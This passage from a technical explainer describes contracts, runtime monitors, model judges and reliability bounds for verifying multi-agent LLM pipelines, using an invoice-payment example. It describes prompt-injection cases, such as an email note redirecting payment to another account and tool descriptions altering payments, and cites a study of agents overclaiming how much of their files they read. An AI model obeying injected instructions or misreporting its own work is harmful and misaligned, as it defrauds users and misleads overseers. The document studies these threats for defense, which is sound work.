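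Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The outcome is unsafe only if both choose 1, and the team earns most when the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If each agent's shield must account for anything the other agent might do, both shields have to block 1, and the team loses its best option. But if the second agent is obliged to always choose 0, the first agent's shield can safely allow 1.

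Each agent in their method may assume that all the others keep their obligations. A program certifies the whole set of obligations before training:

1. It checks that the obligations together imply the safety requirement for the team.
2. It lists every combination of a state of the environment and the current status of each obligation.
3. It removes every combination in which an agent has already broken an obligation, or in which no set of permitted actions is certain to lead to another combination on the list.
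4. It repeats step 3 until nothing more drops out, and certifies the obligations if the starting combination is still on the list.

The researchers prove that agents restricted to the permitted actions satisfy the team's requirement in every run. The proof covers only safety properties, as expected from the theory. Brorholt and colleagues had earlier avoided circular assumptions by ordering the agents and letting each rely only on those before it.

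Adalat and colleagues tested 15 variants of learning algorithms in six simulated environments. In three environments, the safety requirement could not be split into independent shields, because each shield would have had to allow for anything the other agents might do. Where independent shields were possible, the contracts increased the reward. The method needs a finite model of the environment that preserves everything relevant to safety. A warehouse simulation can provide such a model, but nobody has one that covers everything a supplier might write in an email.

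In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) use contracts to divide a task among agents with different abilities. In one example, agents that move like a chess knight, rook and king travel through a maze and press plates to open gates for each other. Each contract covers one part of the task and includes a required probability of success. Any agent that can meet the contract can take over that part. On three benchmarks with five training runs each, every trained team succeeded in all its final tests, and comparable methods needed roughly 7 to 11 times as much training time.

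Their method assumes that an agent with nothing to do does not interfere with the others. This assumption would be risky in the invoice pipeline, where a currency tool that nobody calls can still change a payment through its description. A contract covers only the events and variables in *V*. If *V* includes calls and results but not tool descriptions, the contracts cannot express this influence, and a derivation from them could miss it.

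### The cost of verifying agents together

Without contracts, the company could try to verify the pipeline as a single system using a *model checker*, a program that explores every state a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a requirement. But the agents' state counts multiply, so three agents with 1,000 states each have up to a billion combined states.

Dantas and colleagues set out how the cost grows in their August 2026 survey:

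| Question | Cost |
|---|---|
| Does one agent satisfy a requirement in a standard branching-time logic (CTL)? | Grows as a polynomial of the size of the agent's model |
| Do several agents running together satisfy it? | PSPACE-complete in the size of the agents |
| Can a group of agents force an outcome, if every agent sees the full state? | Polynomial in a basic strategic logic (ATL), doubly exponential in a richer one (ATL*) |
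| Can they force it if each sees only part of the state and remembers everything it has seen? | Undecidable, even in the basic logic |

PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but nobody knows an algorithm that solves them all in polynomial time. No algorithm can answer every case of an undecidable problem, however long it runs. The undecidable row is the realistic one for questions about strategy, since agents built on language models do not see each other's internal reasoning. The company's three requirements concern only what happens in the trace, so the PSPACE-complete row applies to them.

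These are worst-case results, and a particular pipeline may be much easier. Still, the survey found that verified systems handle plans of only 5 to 30 actions, while a long software task may need hundreds. Only two of the studies it reviewed dealt with verifying several agents. Both reduced the system to a single automaton (a machine with a fixed set of states) and did not model the agents as separate parties acting at the same time.

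With contracts, the company could avoid building the combined system with a billion states. It would check each agent against its own contract and then check the implications between the contracts, such as "K2 implies D".

But each of those checks has to succeed. The company cannot inspect the vendor's reader or the accounting firm's payer, so it can only test them. Under the theory by Benveniste and colleagues, testing can prove that a component breaks its contract, but not that it keeps it. They also note that data with infinitely many possible values, such as free text, can make contracts impossible to analyse directly. Engineers can then analyse a simplified version, which can prove that the original contract is consistent or compatible but may leave the question open.

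In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found no general framework for verifying arbitrary arrangements of agents part by part. They recommend contracts between agents as a research direction, and consider adapting them to language models, whose output can differ each time, an open challenge. Xiao and colleagues later published a system that checks each contract for consistency and compatibility and looks for conflicts between contracts. They describe it as a first step towards composing and refining contracts for agents.

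A component whose output varies can still meet a contract, because the set *M* can contain as many different behaviours as a model can produce. But every one of those behaviours has to lie in *G* ∪ ¬*A*. If the payer's model copies the approved amount correctly only 999 times out of 1,000, the payer does not meet P1, and the derivation for the invoice pipeline cannot use the payer's contract.

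## What can a contract say about a language-model component?

In the derivation for the invoice pipeline, the checker's builders assumed that the reader passes on each invoice's values as printed. Such an assumption is useful only if the host checks it each time a record arrives or the reader's own guarantee implies it. When the record contains free text, both may be impossible.

### Two fields in one record

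Suppose the reader's record includes a currency code and a note. This part of a JSON schema describes both fields:

```json
"currency": { "enum": ["USD", "EUR"] },
"note": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 500 }
```

The currency field has two possible values, so the checker's builders can decide what should happen for each and test both. A 500-character note written with only 26 letters and a space has 27⁵⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10⁷¹⁵. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many meaningful ones to list.

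A program can reject the code "EURO" or a note of 501 characters. But the checker's builders also want to assume that the note contains no misleading instruction, and the schema cannot express that. The note "Please use our new account, 7720" is helpful if the supplier wrote it and fraudulent if an impostor did. A program that reads only the note cannot distinguish the two cases, because the text is identical.

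The status of an instruction also depends on the system that receives it. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies prompt injections partly by whether they aim to change an agent's actions or only the arguments and outputs of those actions. This classification depends on what the user authorised and which actions the system offers. The note about account 7720 would change one argument if the user had asked the agent to pay the invoice, but a payment to that account would be a new action if the user had asked only for a summary.

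A contract can sometimes replace a condition on meaning with a stricter condition on form. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, one agent reads untrusted text and may pass only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to the agent that acts. The researchers also limit the length of lists, because a long list of numbers could encode a message. A program can check these restrictions, and a record that passes cannot contain an attacker's sentence.

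They tested the method on three agents:

| Agent | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Calendar scheduling | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The bug-fixing agent lost the most because bug reports contain explanations that don't fit into such fields. Similarly, without a note, the reader in the invoice pipeline could not report that invoice 1042 replaces invoice 1041 unless the schema's author had thought to add a field for replaced invoices.

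The method also does not stop false values, such as the wrong amount in a fraudulent invoice.

### Valid form, wrong meaning

A component built on a language model can guarantee that its output fits a JSON schema, as long as the model finishes the output. *ClaimDB* (2026) explains that software converts the schema into a grammar and, before the model produces each token, rules out every token that would break the grammar. Ordinary code enforces the schema, so the guarantee does not depend on how reliable the model is.

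*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) measured how often output that fits a schema is still wrong. Four open-weight models turned 300 restaurant orders into structured data, and a program compared each result with the correct answer. With the schema enforced, all four models produced valid data every time, but the share of correct results ranged from 2.0% for Gemma-2-2B to 81.3% for GPT-OSS 120B. In one error, a customer asked for two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", and a model ordered two with avocado.

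Enforcing the schema raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of valid outputs from 68.7% to 100%, but its share of correct outputs rose only from 31.7% to 36.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The scoring was strict, so leaving out a default size counted as an error. With the schema enforced, GPT-OSS 120B never accepted an order it should have refused. These models are small or old. Current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could still satisfy the schema.

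Li recommends a further check against the restaurant's catalogue and safety rules, which refuses the order if anything fails.

### What the company can state exactly

Some conditions on a language-model component are as exact as conditions on any other program, because checking them does not require understanding any text:

| Kind of condition | Example | What the checking program needs |
|---|---|---|
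| Type | The amount is a number | The message |
| Allowed values | The currency is USD or EUR | The message and a list |
| Permission | The reader cannot call the payment tool | The caller's identity and its permitted tools |
| Order of calls | No payment comes before an approval | The trace so far |
| Count | There is at most one payment call per invoice | A counter for each invoice |
| Budget | The three agents use at most 100,000 tokens | The usage reported after each call |

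Budgets are the easiest part of a contract to combine. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) defines a contract as seven parts: inputs (*I*), outputs (*O*), permitted skills (*S*), resource limits (*R*), time limits (*T*), success criteria (Φ) and conditions for stopping (Ψ). When an agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out must add up to no more than its own. If the company has 100,000 tokens, it could give 40,000 to the reader, 30,000 to the checker and 20,000 to the payer, and keep 10,000 in reserve. If each agent stays within its share, the whole pipeline stays within the total, whatever the agents write to each other.

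The host gets a call's token count only after the call ends. Ye and Tan ran a pipeline of three research agents on 50 topics, and the budgets handed out never exceeded the total budget. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. To prevent this, a host could cap the length of each reply and refuse any call whose input and longest possible reply would not fit within the remaining budget.

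A token budget also limits only resource use. On 70 programming problems, agents with limits on tokens and attempts used 90% fewer tokens than agents without a token limit. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for the other agents, though chance could explain that difference.

Each success criterion has a weight, and an agent fulfils the contract when the total weight of the criteria it meets reaches a threshold. If "the account is approved" had a weight of 0.2 and the threshold were 0.8, a payment to an unapproved account could still count as a success. To prevent this, the company would need to make its three payment requirements compulsory.

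### ContrAgent

ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' system for checking agents' tool calls, reaches its verdicts without a language model. It grew out of open-source software from Sponsio Labs, a company with which two of the three researchers are affiliated.

Its contracts consist of *predicates*, which are tests that a program can carry out at each step:

| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| Call(*T*) | The agent calls tool *T* |
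| Subset(*f*, *S*) | Every value in field *f* belongs to the set *S* |
| Num(*T*, *f*) ≤ *c* | The number in argument *f* of tool *T* is at most *c* |
| Cnt(*T*) ≤ *c* | The agent has called tool *T* at most *c* times |
| OutHas(*T*, *p*) | The result of tool *T* matches the text pattern *p* |

Other predicates cover permissions, token use and whether one agent reads data written by another.

*Linear temporal logic on finite traces* (LTLf) joins these tests into rules about a whole session. It adds four operators to "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→):

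- G φ means that φ is true at this step and every later one.
- F φ means that φ is true at this step or some later one.
- X φ means that φ is true at the next step.
- φ U ψ means that ψ becomes true at some step, and φ is true at every step before it.

Suppose a session handles only invoice 1042, whose purchase order allows $5,000. Let *L* be the list of approved accounts, and suppose the checker approves an invoice by calling a tool named `approve`. The company can then write this guarantee:

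```text
  G (Call(pay) → Subset(account, L))
∧ G (Call(pay) → Num(pay, amount) ≤ 5000)
∧ G (Cnt(pay) ≤ 1)
∧ ((¬Call(pay) U Call(approve)) ∨ G ¬Call(pay))
```

The first three lines are the company's requirements. The last line forbids any payment before an approval, and its second half allows sessions with no payment. The limit of 5,000 is a constant, so the host would have to fill it in from the company's records for each invoice.

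To show all the possible verdicts, suppose the contract also assumes that the currency server never returns an error:

```text
G ¬OutHas(convert, "error")
```

Every LTLf formula corresponds to an automaton that reads the trace one step at a time. The automaton for the guarantee needs only three states:

1. It starts in **waiting**. An approval moves it to **open**, and a payment moves it to **broken**.
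2. In **open**, it allows a payment that satisfies the first three lines. Any step that makes one of those lines false moves it to **broken**.
3. It never leaves **broken**.

The count of payments is stored outside the automaton, which reads only whether Cnt(pay) ≤ 1 is true. The assumption has its own, smaller automaton. (In practice, ContrAgent does not build the full automata. It stores the part of each formula that remains to be satisfied and updates it after each step.)

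From the two automata, ContrAgent derives one of three verdicts:

- **Active** means that neither the assumption nor the guarantee has failed for good.
- **Fail** means that the guarantee has failed for good but the assumption has not.
- **Idle** means that the assumption has failed for good, so the contract no longer requires anything of the agent.

Here is a trace in which the payer tries to pay twice:

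| Step | Call | State of the guarantee | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | convert(4500, EUR, USD), which returns 4995 | Waiting | Active |
| 2 | approve(1042, 3391, 4995) | Open | Active |
| 3 | pay(1042, 3391, 4995) | Open | Active |
| 4 | pay(1042, 3391, 4995) | Broken | Fail |

Steps 3 and 4 are identical, so a check that evaluated each call separately would give both the same result. When ContrAgent runs alongside the agents, it evaluates step 4 before the payment tool runs. It blocks the call, removes it from the trace and sends the model the rule that the call would have broken.

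If the currency server had returned an error at step 1, the verdict on the recorded trace would have been idle from then on, even after the second payment, so the company should leave that assumption out.

Liveness rules, such as G (Call(pay) → F Call(confirm)), which requires a confirmation after every payment, can fail only when the session ends.

The counters track only the events the host reports, so they could miss a payment call that an MCP client resends after a lost connection.

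### How well ContrAgent worked

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | With ContrAgent | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench | Enforce procedures in seven customer-service domains | 90% success on permitted tasks, 98% of forbidden tasks blocked | 64% and 94% with the procedure in the prompt; 24% and 98% with a second model checking each call |
| AgentDojo | Block injected actions in recorded runs of 22 models | 5.3% attack success | 18.0% without it |
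| R-Judge | Recognise unsafe behaviour in 571 records | F1 score of 91.8% | 74.4% for GPT-4o, about 89% for people |
| τ²-bench | Check recorded customer-service runs against written policies | Claude 3.7 completed 0% of tasks correctly and without a violation in all four attempts | 25 to 60% when only the outcome counted |

(An F1 score combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of unsafe cases found.)

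SOPBench was the only test in which ContrAgent supervised agents as they worked. Without supervision, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 91% of the permitted tasks, but only 32% of the forbidden ones were correctly blocked. Adding the contracts made it much safer with almost no loss of success on permitted tasks. With a weaker model, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent blocked 98%. The contracts caught only about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by other agents, and most of the runs they missed involved rules they did not cover.

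The AgentDojo result depended on information a company might not have, because the contracts used the benchmark's reference solutions to decide which recipients and other targets were legitimate for each task. Of the attacks that succeeded, 82% involved no harmful tool call, for example because they changed only the agent's written answer. In the other 18%, each value in the harmful call was legitimate on its own.

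On R-Judge, the contracts came from the benchmark's own list of risk types, and AgentAuditor, which uses a language model as a judge, outperformed them.

The zero on τ²-bench is less alarming than it looks because nearly all of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains correctly and without a violation. An exact check counts breaking a formality the same as issuing an unauthorised refund unless someone ranks the rules.

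In all four tests, ContrAgent used contracts that a language model helped draft and people then inspected. Its verdicts are repeatable, but a badly written rule gives the same wrong verdict every time.

### Contracts that accept several outcomes

A payment is either within the order or not, but other duties have several acceptable results. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes contracts of the form *b* = (*C*, *I*, *A*, *V*, *G*):

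- *C* is the context, including the caller's authority and the evidence the agent needs.
- *I* is the range of requests the contract covers.
- *A* is the set of acceptable outcomes.
- *V* is the procedure for reaching a verdict.
- *G* is a set of operating limits, such as time and cost, plus absolute prohibitions.

(*A* and *G* do not stand for "assumption" and "guarantee" here.)

For the checker, *A* might contain an approval within the order, a rejection with a reason, and a referral to a member of staff. The exact wording and the sequence in which the checker gathered its evidence would not matter. Assume-guarantee contracts also permit sets of behaviours, so the idea is not new in theory. Song contributes a practical format for writing such sets down, with particular attention to when an agent should decline to decide.

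For example, the checker might search for an earlier payment for invoice 1042. An empty result could mean that nobody has paid it, but a timeout isn't evidence either way. Song's format therefore labels each piece of required evidence as resolved, empty, failed or out of date. If the search failed, the checker must report this and either withhold a decision or refer the invoice to a person. The contract's author has to decide for each source whether an empty result counts as proof, because that depends on how complete the payment records are.

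Handoffs follow a similar rule. An agent must list verified facts, guesses and gaps in the evidence separately, and the next agent may not treat a guess as a fact without checking it. When the reader guessed that an invoice was in euros, it could have recorded the guess in this format, but only if its model had identified the currency as a guess.

An agent could satisfy many such contracts by referring everything to a person. Song therefore also counts avoidable referrals, where the agent had enough evidence and authority to decide.

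A verdict can be pass, fail or indeterminate. It combines exact checks with a language model's answers to questions, and an agent passes only if it passes both. For safety rules, an indeterminate verdict counts as a failure.

There is little evidence for the method. Song tested it in code on one small case, which involved allocating 600 kilowatts of demand between two data centres and did not use a language model. One centre had 400 kilowatts available and the other had no record. A version using a common programming shortcut treated the missing record as zero and reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts, while the version that followed the contract reported insufficient evidence. A second case study, about moderating product reviews, uses numbers that Song made up to illustrate the method.

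### A second model as the judge

The reader's summary of invoice 1042 omitted the note that it replaced an earlier invoice. The company wants the reader to guarantee that each summary is faithful to the email, but no predicate over tool calls can express this.

Exact checks can cover part of it. The reader could copy the passage that supports each value, and a program could confirm that the passage occurs in the email. But the program could not check whether the reader had left out an important passage.

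A second language model could check the summary against the email for missing important information. This *model judge* can check the condition for every record without a person reading each one. But the company's guarantee then covers only the judge's answer, which can be wrong and can change from one run to the next.

The amount of variation depends on the question and the model. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts and then repeated the identical test. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed for 21.2% of the prompts, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. A company that pays or rejects invoices one at a time therefore can't rely much on a stable average. Most of the changes occurred where GPT-4.1 had rated the two answers similarly. The outcome changed for 43.4% of exact ties,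 but for only about 5% of the prompts with the clearest preferences.

Newer judges with more specific questions have been more consistent. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked agents' work against detailed criteria. Two runs disagreed with each other on 3.29% of decisions, and one of them disagreed with a person on 3.61%. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three judges assessed how agents handled risky situations. Each judge gave the same verdict in all three runs for 86.6 to 98.8% of cases, depending on the judge and the question.

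*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) shows how to limit a judge's role. The study examined whether agents that reviewed files claimed to have read more than they had. A program first identified from each transcript the files and lines the agent had read. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified only the 774 runs with gaps, according to whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it or claimed complete coverage. When this step was repeated eight times, the judge gave the same verdict every time on 91.1% of these runs.

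Repeating a judgement can identify doubtful cases for a person to review. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a model that estimates how likely an answer is to meet a criterion. In one set of answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed over five runs, and the average estimate for each of those was between 0.4 and 0.6.

But a judge can also be consistently wrong. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator and several models decided whether each of 492 sentences in 100 summaries was faithful to its source. The best model, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the worst disagreed on up to 28.6%. These are small models. The test covered only sentences in the summaries, so it did not measure whether judges notice omissions.

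*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found that when a judge and people disagreed about faithfulness, the judge often gave high scores to text that closely followed the source's wording but conveyed little of its meaning. The judge also marked down sound inferences because the source had not stated them outright. Such a judge might give a high score to a summary of invoice 1042 that copied every figure but omitted the caveat.

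Even a fairly accurate judge can create a lot of work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries are unfaithful and the judge misclassifies 10% of both the faithful and the unfaithful ones. It catches 18 of the 20 but also flags 98 of the 980 faithful ones. The company's staff must then review 116 invoices to find 18 problems, and two unfaithful summaries still get through.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a group is worth with the formula

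*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges, ρ was 0.56, so *n*ₑ = 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single judge.

Using judges from different companies made little difference, since leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) had three models look for errors planted in answers based on documents, and found no general tendency for a model to miss errors more often in its own answers than in other models' answers.

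The company can still include a judge in an exact contract. If the host offers the judge as a tool that answers only "yes" or "no", ContrAgent can enforce the rule that no approval comes before a "yes":

```text
(¬Call(approve) U OutHas(judge, "yes")) ∨ G ¬Call(approve)
```

The rule guarantees only that the judge answered "yes", so how often the judge is right has to be measured separately. Restricting the judge to two answers also limits the damage from a hostile email. Because the judge has to read the email, an injection might change its answer, but it could not send a sentence through the judge to the checker.

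## If each agent usually keeps its contract, how reliable is the whole?

A single error breaks an exact contract, so an agent that only usually behaves well cannot meet one. A probabilistic contract instead states how often a component meets its requirements. The company can then try to calculate how often the whole pipeline will meet its own requirements.

### Contracts that allow for failure

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds such a contract from four parts:

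- *Preconditions* must hold before the agent starts.
- *Invariants* are conditions on the agent's state at every step.
- *Governance rules* limit its actions, for example by capping what it may spend.
- *Recovery* lists corrective actions for when something goes wrong.

Invariants and governance rules can be hard or soft. An agent breaches the contract if it breaks a hard constraint even once, but it may break a soft one for a while if it recovers. For the payer, "pay only approved accounts" would be hard, and "put a reference in the company's format on each payment" could be soft.

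An agent satisfies a contract at level (*p*, δ, *k*) over a session of *T* steps if two things are true whenever the preconditions hold:

- With probability at least *p*, it breaks no hard constraint during the session.
- With probability at least *p*, whenever the share of soft constraints it meets falls below 1 − δ, that share returns to at least 1 − δ within *k* steps.

Suppose the payer has ten soft constraints, with δ = 0.1 and *k* = 3. If it breaks two at once, it has three steps to fix at least one. But it may break one of the ten at every step, because meeting 90% of them is within the tolerance. A constraint that matters on its own should therefore be hard.

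The value of *p* also means little without the session length. If an agent has a 99% chance of keeping its hard constraints at each step, independently of the other steps, it has a 90% chance of getting through 10 steps without a breach, but only a 37% chance of getting through 100.

Recovery improves the figures for soft constraints. If an agent slips at 1% of steps and recovery works 95% of the time, the chance of an unrepaired slip in 100 steps is at most 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 5%. Bhardwaj presents this as a rise in compliance from 37% to 95%, but only the second figure includes sessions in which the agent slipped and recovered. Recovery also doesn't help with a payment to the wrong account, which the company may never get back.

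In 1,980 test sessions with seven models, agents under contract met 88 to 100% of hard constraints, depending on the model. The monitor found 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. Those agents had no means of reporting violations, so the comparison shows only that monitoring finds them.

To estimate *p*, the company has to run each agent many times. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, calculates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points in a pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. Even with 100 runs, 95 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 89% to 98%.

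### Conditions for joining two agents

When agent A hands its work to agent B, their contracts combine into one contract for the pair if four conditions hold. These conditions refer to a *handoff invariant*, which is a requirement on the transfer itself, for example that the message arrives unchanged.

| Condition | What it requires | Example with the checker and the payer |
|---|---|---|
| Interface compatibility | B accepts the type of output that A produces | The approved amount is a number |
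| Assumption discharge | A's guarantee and the handoff invariant imply B's preconditions | The amount is in dollars |
| Governance consistency | B's rules forbid nothing that A's rules allow | See below |
| Recovery independence | B's preconditions still hold after A has recovered from an error | If the checker rewrites a badly formatted approval, the amount is still in dollars |

The first two come from the older theory of contracts, and Bhardwaj added the others for agents. Recovery independence is useful because a repair that works for one agent can spoil the next agent's input.

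The reader is allowed to open emails, but a careful company would forbid the checker to do so. If the company applies governance consistency literally, the pair then fails the condition, even though separating their permissions makes the pipeline safer. The company could remove the conflict by applying each agent's rules only to that agent's own actions.

### The product rule

When contracts hold only with some probability, a fifth condition comes in. Let *A* be the event that agent A keeps its contract, *H* the event that the handoff invariant holds, and *B* the event that agent B keeps its contract. For any three events,

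P(*A* ∩ *H* ∩ *B*) = P(*A*) · P(*H* | *A*) · P(*B* | *A* ∩ *H*),

where P(*H* | *A*) is the probability of *H* in those runs where *A* happens. The fifth condition, *conditional independence*, is

P(*B* | *A* ∩ *H*) = P(*B* | *H*).

Once the handoff has gone well, in other words, B's chance of success no longer depends on how A did. Substituting this into the line above gives the product rule:

P(*A* ∩ *H* ∩ *B*) = P(*A*) · P(*H* | *A*) · P(*B* | *H*).

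Only P(*A*) is an overall rate. The handoff's reliability must come from runs in which A kept its contract, and B's from runs in which the handoff went well. Bhardwaj writes the rule as *p*_A · *p*_B · *p*_h and defines *p*_h only as the probability that the handoff invariant holds, so a reader could easily use an overall rate there by mistake.

The accounting firm could make a similar mistake with the payer. If it tests the payer on neat approvals that it wrote itself, the success rate may be too high, because the checker's real approvals may be harder. Conditional independence can also fail because of the invoice. The checker might only just handle an invoice with an unusual layout correctly, and the same invoice might then confuse the payer.

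For a longer chain, the rule multiplies the rates of all the agents and handoffs. With three agents at 0.95 and two handoffs at 0.98, the result is 0.95³ × 0.98² = 0.823.

If every figure after the first is a conditional rate, measured on runs in which everything earlier succeeded, this product is exact. If the company has only overall rates, the product assumes that failures are independent, which is a guess. Adding the failure rates is safer, because the chance that at least one part fails cannot exceed their sum. Here the sum is 3 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.19, so the chain succeeds at least 81% of the time, however the failures are related. It also cannot succeed more often than its least reliable part.

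| Chain | Product | Floor without independence | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents at 0.95, two handoffs at 0.98 | 0.823 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Five agents at 0.95, four handoffs at 0.98 | 0.714 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Four agents at 0.75, perfect handoffs | 0.316 | 0 | 0.75 |

The company loses little by using the floor in the top row. In the bottom row the floor is zero, which is correct but useless. Each of the four agents might fail on a different quarter of the tasks, and then no task would succeed. If all four failed on the same quarter, the chain would succeed 75% of the time. The floor is above zero only when the average reliability of *m* parts exceeds 1 − 1/*m*.

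### Chains and redundant checkers

Agents often fail on the same tasks, which statisticians call positive dependence. This can make the product too low or too high, depending on what the agents are for.

Take two agents that each fail 10% of the time, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. The covariance, which measures how far the failures overlap beyond chance, is ρ × 0.1 × 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.081, and it raises the chance that both succeed and the chance that both fail by the same amount:

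| Outcome | Independent | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 81% | 89.1% |
| Exactly one fails | 18% | 1.8% |
| Both fail | 1% | 9.1% |

In a chain, both agents must succeed. Multiplying their success rates gives 81%, but the actual rate is 89.1%, so multiplying underestimates the chain's reliability. If the agents are instead redundant checkers, each able to stop a bad invoice, one gets through only when both fail. Multiplying their failure rates leads the company to expect to miss 1% of bad invoices, but it actually misses 9.1%, only slightly fewer than with a single checker.

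Bhardwaj had warned that multiplying the agents' individual reliabilities would overstate the reliability of the whole when the agents share a model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that this product instead understates the reliability of a two-agent chain with positive dependence, while assuming independence overstates the reliability of redundant agents. For a longer chain, guaranteeing that the product is an underestimate requires a stronger condition, such as each agent's success being positively associated with the joint success of all the agents after it.

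The invoice pipeline can be both kinds of system at once. A valid invoice is paid only if the reader, the checker and the payer all succeed. If the company adds another checker, a fraudulent invoice gets through only when both checkers miss it. If the company used one multiplied figure for both purposes, it would understate how many valid invoices it pays and overstate how much fraud it stops.

Failures may also not be positively dependent. If the reader failed only on scanned invoices and the checker only on euro invoices, and no scanned invoice was in euros, their failures would never coincide. The product would then overstate even the chain's reliability.

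### What happened when two agents shared a model

In August 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues published an experiment on how far agents' failures overlap. They ran 18,000 "missions", each a retail or financial task such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. One agent worked on the task, then handed it to a second, and a program scored both against known answers. The first agent always used Mistral's mistral-small-24b. The second used the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller Mistral model in another 6,000, and a Google model in the rest.

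| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, when either does | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-small-24b (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 784 |
| ministral-8b (same vendor) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| gemma-3-12b-it (different vendor) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. A ratio of 1 would mean no association between the two agents' failures.

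The 90.0% comes only from the 6,000 missions in which both agents used the same model. At least one agent failed in 2,418 of those missions, and both failed in 2,177, or 36.3% of the 6,000. If failures were independent, both would have failed in 14.6%. Treated as a chain, the pair succeeded in 59.7% of missions, far more than the 38.1% expected from multiplying their individual success rates.

Changing the second agent's model significantly weakened the association. It did so again in two smaller experiments, one with two parallel agents and one with three agents that voted. Changing the vendor as well made no reliable difference. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that agents from different vendors would be the least alike, and they report that they were wrong.

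The two right-hand columns rank the vendors differently. The smaller Mistral model is weaker and often failed alone, which lowers the share of joint failures but doesn't show that its errors are less related to the first agent's. The odds ratio is less sensitive to differences in failure rates, and on that measure the gap between the vendors could be due to chance. The researchers chose to rely on the odds ratio after seeing the data, but they also report the measure they had planned to use, which still shows that sharing a model matters.

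The vendor result covers only one substitute from each side, so it can't show that vendor diversity is useless. But it agrees with the finding by Hossain and colleagues that judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company.

The overlap may have several causes. A failed first step can spoil the second agent's input, but that doesn't explain why parallel agents, which never saw each other's work, also failed together. Agents that run the same model may share its weaknesses. Some tasks may also be hard for any model, which would explain why the association stayed strong when the models differed. The experiment can't fully separate these causes, partly because the substitute models also differed in ability.

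As a check, the researchers kept two of the three voting agents on the same model while they changed the third. The association between the unchanged pair did not change in any of 15 comparisons, so the effects probably came from changing the model and not from another difference between the runs.

The size of the overlap may not hold for stronger models. All three models were small and failed on more than a third of the tasks. When the much stronger grok-4.5 took the first step, it failed in 1.7% of 1,901 missions, and the second agent's failure rate fell to 5.9%. Both agents failed in 33 of the 113 missions with any failure (29.2%). The association was still strong, since the second agent failed every time the first did.

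Voting helped little when agents shared a model. A worker in the three-agent experiment failed about 39% of the time. If failures were independent, a majority of three such workers would fail 34% of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate about 37% when failures are as closely associated as they were in the experiment, although the pairwise figures alone do not determine the exact rate.

### A floor from measured overlaps

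Multiplying the agents' reliabilities assumes too much about how their failures overlap, and the simple lower bound uses no information about the overlap. Bhardwaj and colleagues measure some of the overlap and calculate the lowest overall reliability consistent with those measurements.

Suppose three agents each succeed on 90% of tasks. The simple floor for all three succeeding together is 70%. If tests show that each pair succeeds together on 87% of tasks, the floor rises to 84%. The second agent succeeds on 87 of the first agent's 90 percentage points, and so does the third, so all three must succeed together on at least 87 + 87 − 90 = 84% of tasks. They can't do so on more than 87%, because no pair does.

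For larger groups and uncertain measurements, the researchers use *linear programming*, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value of a sum under linear constraints. With four agents, the calculation goes like this:

1. List the 16 possible patterns of success and failure, and give each an unknown probability.
2. Measure how often each agent succeeds and how often each pair succeeds together, which gives 4 + 6 = 10 rates.
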